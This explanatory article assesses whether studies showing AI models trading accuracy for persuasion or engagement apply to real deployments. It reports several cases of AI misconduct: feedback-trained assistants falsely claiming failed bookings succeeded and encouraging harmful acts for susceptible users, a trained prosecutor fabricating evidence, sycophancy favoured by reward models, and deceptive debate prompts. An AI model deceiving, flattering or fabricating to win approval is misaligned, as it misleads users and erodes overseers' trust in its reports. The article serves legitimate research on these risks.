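# External validity of studies showing AI trading accuracy for persuasion or engagement

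## What the studies claim and what it takes to generalise them

Several studies report that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, become less accurate when someone instructs, selects or trains them to persuade people or to keep people coming back. Campaigns, shops and advertisers have reasons to use models for persuasion, and companies that sell chatbots have reasons to want people to return. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o persuaded British adults most when its instructions stressed facts and evidence, but an automated fact-checker rated only 62% of its checkable claims accurate under those instructions, against 78% under others.

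It is unclear how far this result applies to everyday use of AI. The researchers recruited paid volunteers from an online platform, assigned them a political issue to discuss, and instructed the model to persuade them. None of these conditions hold when someone asks an assistant about a mortgage, though a few do when someone argues with a campaign's chatbot. How far a study's result holds for other people, systems, outcomes and settings is called its external validity.

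### The content effect and the audience effect

The studies bear on two claims. The first, the content effect, is that optimising a model for persuasion or engagement makes its statements less accurate. The second, the audience effect, is that people end up with less accurate beliefs, or act differently, as a result. Persuasion means a change in someone's stated attitude, belief or behaviour towards a position the model argues for. Engagement means how much people use, return to, approve of or react to a system or its output. Accuracy means the share of a model's checkable factual claims that a rater judges correct, unless a study defines it otherwise.

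Evidence for the content effect is not yet evidence for the audience effect. A researcher can test the content effect by fact-checking transcripts, whether or not anyone believed them. Testing the audience effect requires asking people the right question. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion by how much participants' agreement with statements of political opinion changed on a scale from 0 to 100. But an opinion about rail fares, for example, is neither true nor false, so a change in agreement cannot by itself show that anyone came away misinformed. A participant might change her view because of nine sound claims and forget the tenth, which was wrong.

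In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind also measured a model's behaviour separately from its effect on people. Across nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, they recorded how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and how often participants changed their beliefs or behaviour. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a cue when its instructions asked for them, and 8.8% when the instructions gave it a covert goal, asked for no such cues and told it not to deceive. Both versions moved opinion more than static information cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two. In the finance studies, the explicit instruction did strengthen beliefs more often. A manipulative cue is not the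 same as a false claim, and failing to detect a difference does not prove that none exists. Still, the policy result is a reason not to infer how much a model influences people from how often it uses such cues.

### How researchers optimise models and score the results

Much of the dispute depends on how a model was made persuasive. The simplest technique is prompting, in which someone writes an instruction that the model follows for the length of the conversation. A company that builds a product on a model usually puts its instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message and the user does not normally see. Prompting does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine what the model writes.

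Fine-tuning changes a trained model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as conversations in which earlier participants changed their minds, so that it learns to imitate those examples. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights using scores given to the model's own replies, making high-scoring kinds of reply more likely, so it needs no examples to copy. Human scores are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how well a reply will score.

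A reward model can also steer a chatbot's replies without changing the chatbot's weights. In part of their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a model draft 12 or 20 candidate replies at each turn and sent the participant the one their reward model predicted would be most persuasive. The term "trained optimisation" covers both this kind of selection and changes to the weights, as long as a measure of persuasion or engagement guides them. "Prompted optimisation" means using only an instruction to the model.

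Every human participant in an experiment costs money, so researchers often use language models instead. A simulated user is a language model that plays the customer, voter, reader or conversation partner. An LLM judge is a language model that rates or labels another model's output, for example as false or manipulative. A study can use one without the other. Akbulut and colleagues took their main results from conversations with real people but used a judge to find the manipulative cues, after comparing its labels with 5,401 annotations from crowd-workers and with others from experts. The 62% and 78% above also come from a judge, a version of GPT-4o with web search, which scored each claim from 0 to 100. Claims that scored above 50 counted as accurate.

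Most results are in percentage points, the difference between two percentages or between two averages on a 0–100 scale. A fall from 78% to 62% is 16 percentage points, or about a fifth of the starting figure. Persuasion gains look very different in absolute and relative terms. Averaged across models, the facts-and-evidence prompt shifted opinion by 10.60 points and a bare instruction to be persuasive shifted it by 8.34, a gap that can correctly be reported as either 2.3 points or 27%.

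### What can change between a study and the world

Methodologists commonly divide external validity into four dimensions, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists as persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. The paper adapts an established framework from the social sciences to trials of AI.

Most criticism of experiments starts with the choice of participants, with some reason. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between participants in India and those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 pairwise tests, but most comparisons between Britain and the United States showed no significant difference. Results from British participants may therefore apply fairly well to Americans but poorly to Indians.

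In this field, the treatment is a specific version of a model with specific instructions. Because companies update their models often, sometimes during a trial, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the version in advance. It also recommends treating a single study as "informative about a specific configuration", not about AI in general.

Outcomes differ when researchers measure something other than what people care about, such as a survey answer instead of a vote, or an attitude five minutes later instead of months later. In the Google DeepMind health studies, participants chose between two invented food supplements. The conditions differed in how much participants' preferences changed, but not detectably in whether participants gave up part of a bonus for a trial pack or asked to consult an adviser.

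Settings include everything around the conversation, such as the country, the topic, the payment and the consent form. Some differences between a study and the situation it is meant to inform are easier to correct than others. If a study includes both young and old participants, analysts can reweight the data to match an older population, provided they have measured whatever makes people respond differently. If every participant was paid, reweighting can't show what unpaid people would have done, because the data contain none of them. Analysts then have to argue from outside knowledge that payment makes no difference, or someone has to run another study.

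How much of a result has to generalise depends on how it will be used. The size of an effect carries over if optimisation would make about the same difference in the target setting, say a shopping assistant, as it did in the study. The sign carries over if the two differences are in the same direction. If a loss of 16 points in an experiment becomes a loss of 2 points in a product, the sign has carried over but most of the size has not. A regulator weighing harms against benefits needs the size, but the sign is enough to show whether there is any trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. Generalising the sign also requires weaker assumptions, because many differences between the laboratory and the world can shrink an effect without reversing it. The best evidence for a sign is finding it repeatedly under deliberately varied conditions, with other models, countries and measures.

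The direction of an effect sometimes changes between settings. In the health studies, people who talked to a model given a goal but no manipulative instructions were less likely to strengthen their existing preference than people who read the cards, while in the finance studies they were more likely to. The effect on accuracy may reverse too. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) reports that, in debates between models, optimising for persuasion frequently matched or beat optimising for truth on questions outside the training set. This does not contradict the GPT-4o finding, because accuracy there meant right answers to test questions, not honest claims to a voter. But it does show that optimising for persuasion does not always reduce accuracy.

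AI adds optimisation pressure, which the standard list covers only loosely. This is how hard, for how long and by what measure someone pushes a system towards persuasion or engagement. It is part of the treatment, but it deserves separate attention because a drug stays the same after its trial, whereas a company can go on optimising a chatbot long after an experiment has ended, against a measure the experimenters never used. The pressure can also change how a system behaves on tasks it was not trained on. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models that took up misaligned strategies while training to persuade and showed the same pattern in persuasion tasks outside their training. The misalignment could be reduced. Combining guidance on acceptable strategies, a small amount of fine-tuning on clean demonstrations and penalties in the reward gave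 a better balance of persuasiveness and alignment than any one of them alone. So two systems under equal pressure to persuade may differ in accuracy because of what else their developers reward.

### Three deployments

"AI in ordinary use" is too broad a category to generalise any of these results to. At least three kinds of deployment matter, and they differ mainly in where the pressure to sacrifice accuracy comes from.

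An operator may instruct a model to persuade. A political party might run a chatbot that argues for its candidate, or a shop might run one that negotiates prices. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* cites existing work on models that haggle, ask for charitable donations and promote wellness programmes. Experiments that prompt a model to persuade closely resemble this case, because the type of instruction is the same, the position to argue for comes from outside the conversation, and the same model would probably write much the same things. The operator may well push harder than the experimenter, by trying a hundred prompts and keeping the one that sells best. The findings transfer less easily to a different audience, since voters, unlike study participants, are not paid to stay and talk.

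The developer of a consumer assistant may train it on users' ratings, or judge new versions by how many people return, without telling it to argue for anything. The likely fault is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Because this pressure acts through training and favours approval, an experiment that instructs a model to change someone's mind on immigration is a poor match for this deployment. Such an experiment doesn't even show whether the pressure would make the assistant more or less accurate, since users may reward false reassurance they enjoy or penalise mistakes they catch. Experiments that optimise models against human feedback are a closer match, and some have found an increase in deceptive behaviour.

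The remaining case is a generator of content that competes for buyers, votes or clicks, such as product descriptions, campaign posts or headlines. Here the pressure comes from selection among rivals, since text that sells is used again, perhaps without anyone having asked for exaggeration. Experiments that train models on an audience's choices imitate this pressure better than prompting does, though they often use simulated audiences. Conversation experiments also tend to overstate how much such content affects its audience, because readers of an advertisement cannot reply to it. Hackenburg and colleagues found GPT-4o 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a static 200-word message.

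### Five objections

Critics who doubt that the findings carry over to any of these deployments have five main arguments.

1. Simulated users and LLM judges replace people in many of the studies, so the results may reflect the habits of the substitutes.
2. Attitude shifts fade, and a change that vanishes in a few weeks has little practical importance.
3. Effects per exposure are small, too small for one conversation or message to alter what most people do.
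4. Experimenters tell models to persuade, whereas developers of everyday assistants train them for other ends and give them no such order.
5. Laboratories differ from deployment, where people can leave, check a claim elsewhere or never start the conversation.

Evidence that persuasive effects fade weakens only claims about the effect on audiences. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary, reports that roughly a third of the shift in one election experiment remained a month later. Even if none had remained, a false claim by the chatbot about a candidate's record would still have been false. Small effects per exposure likewise limit how much a single false claim can influence each reader, which makes the number of readers important, but they don't change how often a model makes false claims.

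The objection about instructions applies mainly to the content effect. If models lose accuracy only when they are told to win an argument, an assistant without that instruction may stay accurate, and the concern is limited to operators who give it. But the objection does not show that training models to persuade is safer than instructing them to, since training can push a model towards persuasion much harder than a sentence in a prompt can.

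Simulation is harder to classify because simulated audiences and automated judges threaten different claims. A study with no human audience has no direct evidence of an audience effect, however realistic its simulated voters sound. A poor judge can create or hide a content effect by mislabelling claims. A simulated audience can also distort the content, because what a model writes depends partly on what its partner types. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues in dialogues with synthetic participants than with real ones, probably because the two converse differently.

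The gap between laboratory and deployment matters for both claims, but more for the audience effect. An expert whose reaction Science Media Centre Spain published pointed out that the British participants all lived in one country, were paid and had given informed consent after a briefing, which are not the conditions of a real campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves note that, outside a survey, people may not choose to sustain the long, fact-heavy conversations that persuaded best. If so, fewer people would hear the inaccurate claims. The claims could also change, because a model has less room to present evidence, good or bad, when the user leaves after one reply.

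## Why pursuing persuasion or engagement could cost accuracy, and when it need not

A content effect is possible in theory because the reward doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose a developer trains a model on how far each reply moves a reader towards some position. A reply that moves her 5 points with a sound statistic gets the same reward as one that moves her 5 points with an invented one, so training makes both kinds more likely. Likewise, if the reward is user approval, a thumbs-up counts the same whether the advice was right or merely welcome. Whether accurate or inaccurate replies come to dominate depends on which score higher and which the model already writes often enough for training to reinforce.

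Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used a reward of this type. They trained a small model by reinforcement learning to change the stance of a second model, which played the listener. The reward rose as the listener's final stance moved closer to the target position. It did not depend on the true state of the world, although the persuading model's prompt included that information. Cheng and You wanted to study persuasion through selective disclosure, without deception, but their reward would have scored a lie as highly as an honest argument that moved the listener to the same stance.

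A reward that ignores truth makes a model less accurate only if false claims persuade better than true ones or are easier to produce. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes two possibilities. People may notice when a model fabricates evidence, which would give true claims an advantage, or a model that is free to ignore the truth may find more compelling arguments.

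### Persuasion with and without lying

Economists study persuasion as a game between a sender, who has or can gather information, and a receiver, who acts on what the sender reports. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A prosecutor wants convictions, and a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, so without evidence the judge acquits everyone. The prosecutor decides what investigation to run but must by law report the full result.

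The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and also for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the judge sees this result, she knows it is right half the time, which is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60 defendants out of 100, even though she knows only 30 are guilty and that he designed the investigation to get convictions.

Everything the prosecutor says is true, so a fact-checker would rate all his claims accurate, even though half the people convicted are innocent. Persuasion by choosing which facts to collect therefore has no content effect. Its effect on the judge's beliefs is also limited, because they must average out to her starting estimate. She puts the chance of guilt at 50% in 60 cases and at zero in the other 40, an average of 30%. She decides 70 cases correctly, as many as if she had acquitted everyone.

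Now suppose the prosecutor can lie. He would report guilt every time, so a rational judge would learn nothing from him and go back to acquitting everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that a sender who must report results truthfully gains at least as much from persuasion as he would in any other communication game. Being able to lie therefore never helps the sender, and can hurt him, when the listener fully understands his motives.

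*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) analyses cases between these extremes. In its example, a country's leader wants a firm to invest and commissions a report from the central bank, which she can sometimes replace with a message of her own. If the bank always resists her, she chooses a vague report and the firm invests 1.5 units on average. If the bank resists only two times in three, the vague report no longer convinces the firm, and she does best by asking for a fully informative one. Average investment falls to 1.33 units, but the firm's expected profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3. Distrust can thus push a sender to give better information, but if the bank resists less than two times in three, even a fully informative report cannot persuade the firm to make a large investment.

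All of this assumes that listeners allow for the sender's motives. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) adds listeners who take messages literally, such as investors who believe a stock analyst's recommendation. The analyst then has a reason to state values above the true ones. Experienced investors discount the exaggeration and still work out the truth. A fact-checker would therefore find the messages inaccurate (a content effect), but only credulous investors would end up with false beliefs (an audience effect).

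If enough of the people whose reactions supply the reward are credulous, inflated claims will score well and become more frequent, even if the model does not understand its listeners.

### Choosing the best of 12 replies

Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model to pick the most persuasive of 12 or 20 drafts. A simple calculation shows how this selection could affect accuracy. Suppose that persuasiveness and accuracy each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) across drafts, with both measured in standard deviations from the average draft. The most persuasive of 12 random drafts is then, on average, about 1.63 standard deviations more persuasive than the mean. If the correlation between persuasiveness and accuracy is *r*, a draft that is one standard deviation more persuasive than average is, on average, *r* standard deviations more accurate. Choosing the most persuasive of 12 drafts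 therefore changes expected accuracy by 1.63 × *r* standard deviations.

| Correlation between persuasiveness and accuracy | Best of 12 | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.33 | −0.37 | −0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.2 | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.50 |

The figures under each "best of" heading are changes in accuracy, in standard deviations. If accuracy varies between drafts with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a change of −0.33 is a loss of 3.3 points. Selecting from more drafts makes the change larger but doesn't affect its direction, which in this model depends only on the correlation. Only data can show whether that correlation is negative, and it could differ between topics, audiences and AI models.

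The relevant correlation is also between accuracy and the reward model's score, which may differ from the drafts' real effect on people. For example, a reward model that has learned to score confident wording highly could select inaccurate drafts that do not persuade people.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version that does not need bell curves. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Let *U* be the share of a model's possible replies that score no higher than a given reply. Picking the highest-scoring of *N* replies changes the average of any trait, such as accuracy, by *N* times the covariance between that trait and *U*^(*N* − 1). With *N* = 12, a reply in the middle of the range has a weight of 0.5^11, or about 0.0005, whereas one at the 95th percentile has a weight of 0.57. The change in accuracy therefore depends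 mainly on how accurate the highest-scoring replies are, and the correlation between score and accuracy across all replies can be a poor guide to that.

Their result for reinforcement learning is similar, except that a few rare replies with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction of the change as optimisation gets stronger. An experiment with weak optimisation might therefore find a change in the opposite direction from the one in a product with strong optimisation.

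Shapira and colleagues also measured how often rewards favour agreement over correction. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring replies made the model more sycophantic and less truthful on those prompts, and had the opposite effect on the rest.

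These results concern agreement with a user, which is closer to engagement than to persuasion. Every prompt also contained a deliberate mistake, so 30–40% is not an estimate for ordinary conversations. When a model almost always corrects the mistake, there are hardly any agreeing replies to select, so selection can do little damage.

### Running out of true claims

If making more claims is more persuasive, accuracy can fall even when true claims persuade as well as false ones. David Rand of MIT, who worked with Hackenburg and colleagues on their experiments with British adults (the British experiments, for short), told Smithsonian Magazine, in remarks that MIT News republished, that someone who needs a million facts will eventually "run out of good ones" and have to use worse ones. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, he says that "it's not like lies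 are more compelling than truth".

Suppose a model can reliably make 10 true claims in favour of a policy, but its instructions lead it to make 16. If half of the extra six happen to be true, 13 of the 16 are true and accuracy falls from 100% to 81%. The listener hears three more true claims than if the model had stopped at 10, but also three false ones.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found the same pattern in a task that didn't involve persuasion. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and varied only the requested length. An automated checker rated 94.5% of the claims accurate in biographies of about 100 words and 90.5% in those of about 500. For descriptions of things other than people, such as viruses, the figure fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

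Longer texts could be less accurate because early mistakes lead to later ones, because the model handles long texts poorly, or because it runs out of the facts it can state most reliably. To test the first explanation, Zhao and colleagues put a mistake into the opening sentence and let the model continue. The remaining sentences were about as accurate as before (91.2% against 90.8%). The amount of preceding text also did not make new text less accurate. Accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it wrote about several, which suggests that running out of reliable facts is the main cause.

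The 4-point loss in the biographies is much smaller than the 16-point gap between prompts in the British experiment. But someone arguing for one side of a policy question can use only the facts that favour that side, so they may run out of good ones sooner than someone writing a biography. By the same argument, the loss should shrink when a model knows more, can search for evidence, or is allowed to stop once it has made its best points.

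### Forces that favour accuracy

Several factors favour accuracy, but they affect what a model learns only if they change the score its developer optimises. The most direct is the audience's own knowledge. A listener who recognises a false claim may stop trusting the speaker, which would make the claim less persuasive and lower its score. This protects people best on subjects they already know, but people often consult chatbots about subjects they do not know.

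Rivals can supply knowledge that the audience lacks. An opponent who has seen the same evidence can point out that a statistic is invented, which makes inventing it a poor strategy. Competition does not help in this way if the rivals never answer each other, so two shops that compete on product descriptions may both exaggerate.

Kamenica and Gentzkow list reputation, which matters when people come back, among the things that can hold a sender to honest reporting, along with contracts and results that others can verify later. How much reputation influences a chatbot depends on when its developer measures success. A rating at the end of a conversation can't reflect a mistake that the user discovers a week later. The number of users who return may reflect it, if they notice the mistake and blame the assistant.

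In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the law keeps the prosecutor honest. They cite *Brady v. Maryland*, in which the United States Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. Kartik and colleagues treat both legal penalties and moral scruples as deterrents that grow with the size of a lie. They also offer a reason for regulation. When deceiving credulous investors is profitable, a financial firm may not choose to separate its research from its investment banking, and a rule requiring the separation protects those investors without harming experienced ones. The threat of a fine changes a chatbot company's incentives, but it affects the chatbot's replies only if developers turn it into a penalty in training or a check on those replies.

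### Persuasion in debates between models

In the experiment that *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* describes, optimising for persuasion often did at least as well as optimising for truth. Two copies of a model read the same story and argued for opposite answers to a question about it. A third copy, which never saw the story, judged who was right. The researchers left the models' weights alone and improved the debaters' instructions, starting with 35 short prompts in seven families, such as rationality, flattery and deception. In each of 20 rounds they discarded the worse half of each family and had a model write variations on the rest. (In a deliberately inept family, kept for comparison, they discarded the better half.)

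They ran this process with two scoring rules. Under the persuasion rule, a prompt scored well if it won debates, whichever answer it defended. Under the truth rule, pairs of prompts scored well if the judge reached the correct answer. The researchers then compared the judge's accuracy on the questions used for selection with its accuracy on new ones. The gap was smaller for the persuasion prompts in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and number of questions, by up to 13.94 percentage points.

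The largest advantage came from the smallest model with only three training questions, few enough that a truth-seeking strategy can easily fit those particular examples. With 100 questions, the persuasion prompts had the smaller gap at two of the three model sizes, by 0.6 and 3.2 points, and the truth prompts had the smaller gap at the third, by 1.6 points. In one run, a prompt's success in debates correlated strongly with the judge's accuracy on new questions (0.892). But that run included the inept prompts, which probably raised the correlation by adding strategies that did badly on both measures.

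A correct verdict does not show how many of the debaters' statements were true. One debater in every match had to defend a wrong answer, and in an example run the deception prompts overtook the rational ones in the last two rounds. The researchers advise against optimising for persuasion alone, because it can reward deceptive strategies. They tested only the Qwen 2.5 family of models, on one reading benchmark, with a model as the judge.

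The debate format also had protections that many products lack. Each debater faced an opponent who had read the same story and could expose false claims in the same transcript. A limit of 150 words per argument left little room for weak claims. A campaign chatbot talking alone with a voter has no such opponent, and it can keep adding claims for as long as the voter keeps reading.

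## Experiments that train models on simulated audiences

The debate experiment changed only the debaters' instructions, but other researchers have changed models' weights by training the models on the reactions of simulated users, shoppers, voters and jurors. Because these audiences included no real people, the results are mainly evidence about the content effect.

### Training for approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that imitated a company training its chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Simulated users rated its replies, and the researchers trained it towards the well-rated replies and away from the badly rated ones, then repeated the process with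 the new version.

In one setting, a user asks the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to give a bad rating if the assistant mentions it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to ask for more details as if nothing had gone wrong, or to cast doubt on the trip. In other settings, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, to leave out the drawbacks of a harmful choice, and to agree with political views, however extreme.

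In a therapy setting, Williams and colleagues had as few as 2% of simulated users reward harmful encouragement. The model still learned to give it to those users, whom it identified from their background descriptions, and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after training, and an average accuracy score could also miss the problem.

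Safeguards only partly helped. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data had little effect, even when they made up 75% of it. In the booking task, removing conversations that a judge model flagged as harmful stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

Williams and colleagues wrote the weaknesses into their simulated users, and they call one of the four settings unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of such users would be enough to cause harm. Their experiment supports that argument but gives no estimate of how many real users would reward a chatbot in this way.

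Since then, researchers have replaced the thumbs-up with scores closer to commercial and political persuasion, such as which of two sales pitches a customer prefers or how much a juror's belief changes. They have also made false statements easier to count by giving the model a source text or a list of evidence to work from.

### Competing for customers, votes and likes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two open models with about 8 billion weights each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to beat a rival at winning over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from congressional candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles, with instructions to stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

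GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people, each with a short biography. One was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each simulated person read two messages, wrote some thoughts about them and chose which product to buy, which candidate to vote for or which post to like.

El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it, and discarded the other message. In text feedback, they did the same but also trained the model to predict what each audience member had written about the messages.

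GPT-4o then judged the messages for five kinds of harm. It checked sales pitches for commercial practices that would probably count as unfair or deceptive, speeches for populist language, and posts for encouragement of unsafe acts. It also checked speeches and posts for "disinformation", defined as any number or other quantitative claim that the source did not contain. This definition would include a true figure from elsewhere but exclude a false claim without a number. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, and a trained model's post put the figure at 80.

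El and Zou report in their abstract that each success came with a harm. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% boost in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML gives the same figures.

The "6.3% increase in sales" is an excess win rate. After rejection fine-tuning, Llama's pitches beat those of the untrained Llama in 56.26% of comparisons, 6.26 percentage points more than the 50% expected if the pitches were equally persuasive. Simulated customers had to buy one of the two products, so total sales could not rise. In a real shop, customers can choose among many products or buy nothing, so the same improvement in the pitch might increase sales by much more or much less.

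The harms are relative increases, often from a very low starting rate. The absolute rates are as follows.

| Task and harm | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections: figures not in the source | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
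| Elections: populist language | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Social media: figures not in the source | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches per 1,000. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or about 31 more posts per 1,000 with an unsupported figure.

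The abstract's sales and election figures also pair a gain from one model or training method with a harm from another. Llama gained 6.3 points in sales with rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came with text feedback, where the gain was 5.9 points. In the elections task, Llama gained 4.9 points with text feedback, but the 22.3% rise in disinformation came from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained 2.4 points. Llama's own rise in disinformation was larger, at 26.2%, so the mismatches do not always exaggerate the harm. However, they prevent readers from working out from the abstract how much accuracy fell for a given gain in sales or votes. Only the social media figures all come from one model and one method, Qwen with text feedback.

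In the social media task, Llama's rate of unsupported figures fell from 7.78% to 5.53% with text feedback, while its posts still beat the untrained model's by 2.4 points. Training for engagement therefore made Llama more accurate by this measure, although it made the other model less accurate. The two finished at fairly similar rates, perhaps because training pulled both towards the amount of numerical detail that this audience liked, but two models are too few to establish that.

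In the sales task, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose by more than half after rejection fine-tuning, but its win rate improved by only 0.08 points. That gain is so small that the model can hardly have traded accuracy for persuasiveness. The extra misrepresentation may have come from the additional training itself. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would show how much of the change depended on the audience's preferences.

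El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models usually won by more than before, but the harms increased less consistently, in 13 of the 20 combinations of model, method and type of harm, compared with 18 for the biographical audience. Populist language and misrepresentation in sales rose every time, while disinformation in the elections task did not change on average.

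This second set of results also gives a rough idea of the noise. An untrained model's messages cannot depend on the audience later used to train it, so its rates should have been about the same in both sets. But untrained Llama put unsupported figures in 7.78% of its social media posts in one set and 5.86% in the other, a gap nearly as large as the fall after training. The published standard deviations come from judging the messages three times, so they probably leave out most of this variation. Qwen's increase on social media with text feedback is harder to attribute to chance. It was three times the gap between Qwen's two starting rates, and Qwen's rate also rose with the demographic audience, though by less, from 2.70% to 4.79%.

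### Persuading a juror

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Boyi Wei and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Princeton University trained models to play a prosecutor in cases heard between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They used 1,121 cases for training and 100 for testing. Each case has a fixed list of evidence, so it is much easier to tell whether the prosecutor has invented something than it would be in an open debate about politics.

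The prosecutor had three rounds to argue for conviction. Its instructions were to reveal the evidence that would most increase the chance of conviction and to be honest about what it presented. After each round, a larger model playing the juror replied and estimated the probability that the defendant was guilty. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was the difference between the juror's final and starting estimates.

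Training worked very well by that measure. Against a stubborn juror, who started with a 10% belief in guilt, training raised the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, and from 0.37 to 0.86 for Qwen3-8B. The juror therefore ended up about 96% sure of guilt on average. Over the same 100 training steps, the number of fabricated claims per game rose from about one to more than six. In one case, the trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note that was not in evidence and surveillance video from a pub, although the trial took place no later than 1913, before surveillance video existed.

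After training against the stubborn juror, nearly every game contained at least one fabricated claim, compared with 73% after training against a neutral juror who started at 50%. The juror's instructions help to explain this. Wei and colleagues told the juror that the prosecutor might withhold evidence, but that any evidence he revealed was true. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the law forces the prosecutor to report honestly. Here the juror believed that such a rule applied, but the prosecutor could break it without penalty. Because the stubborn juror demanded stronger proof but didn't doubt the prosecutor's honesty, the prosecutor could meet that demand by inventing evidence. A juror who suspected fabrication might have rewarded it less.

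Wei and colleagues also measured how strongly the use of each of 42 strategies correlated with the juror's final belief across 8,800 dialogues, after adjusting for the case, the model and the type of prompt. Misrepresenting evidence, telling the juror what to believe and giving false information had some of the strongest positive correlations. The theory of selection leaves open whether false claims have a persuasive advantage, but they did seem to have one with this juror. Several legitimate strategies, including logical argument, also had positive correlations, and the reward did not distinguish between these and the illegitimate ones.

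Training a model to persuade may also improve its legitimate arguments. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), the source of the Old Bailey games, compares models trained against jurors who follow probability theory exactly with models trained against a mixture of jurors. The models trained on the mixture changed beliefs more in unseen cases. Example dialogues suggest they did this by stressing causal links, anticipating counterarguments and using weak evidence more carefully. These examples are weaker evidence than a count of fabrications would be, but an honest prosecutor could use the same skills.

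The trained models also fabricated more outside the courtroom. Wei and colleagues tested them on two tasks from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). In one, a seller persuades a buyer to view a house; in the other, a nutritionist persuades a patient to adopt healthier habits. Neither model had been trained on these tasks, but both made substantially more fabricated claims than before their courtroom training, and Qwen3-8B's count more than doubled. The increase therefore did not depend on the details of the Old Bailey cases, though both new tasks still involved persuading a simulated listener.

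#### Lies or mistakes

To tell whether fabricated claims were lies or mistakes, Wei and colleagues collected 100 from each of three stages of training and asked the models whether each claim was an accurate fact about the case. They either asked the question on its own, alongside the evidence, or interrupted the argument just before the fabricated claim and required the prosecutor to answer truthfully. They treated a claim as deception if the model could recognise it as unsupported, and as hallucination if the model accepted it as true.

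Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise, which suggests that the models were making more obvious inventions. But models from later in training were worse at recognising any given set of fabrications, and all the models did worse in the prosecutor's role than outside it. Since a model answers the question separately from making the claim, a correct answer does not prove that it was lying when it made the claim.

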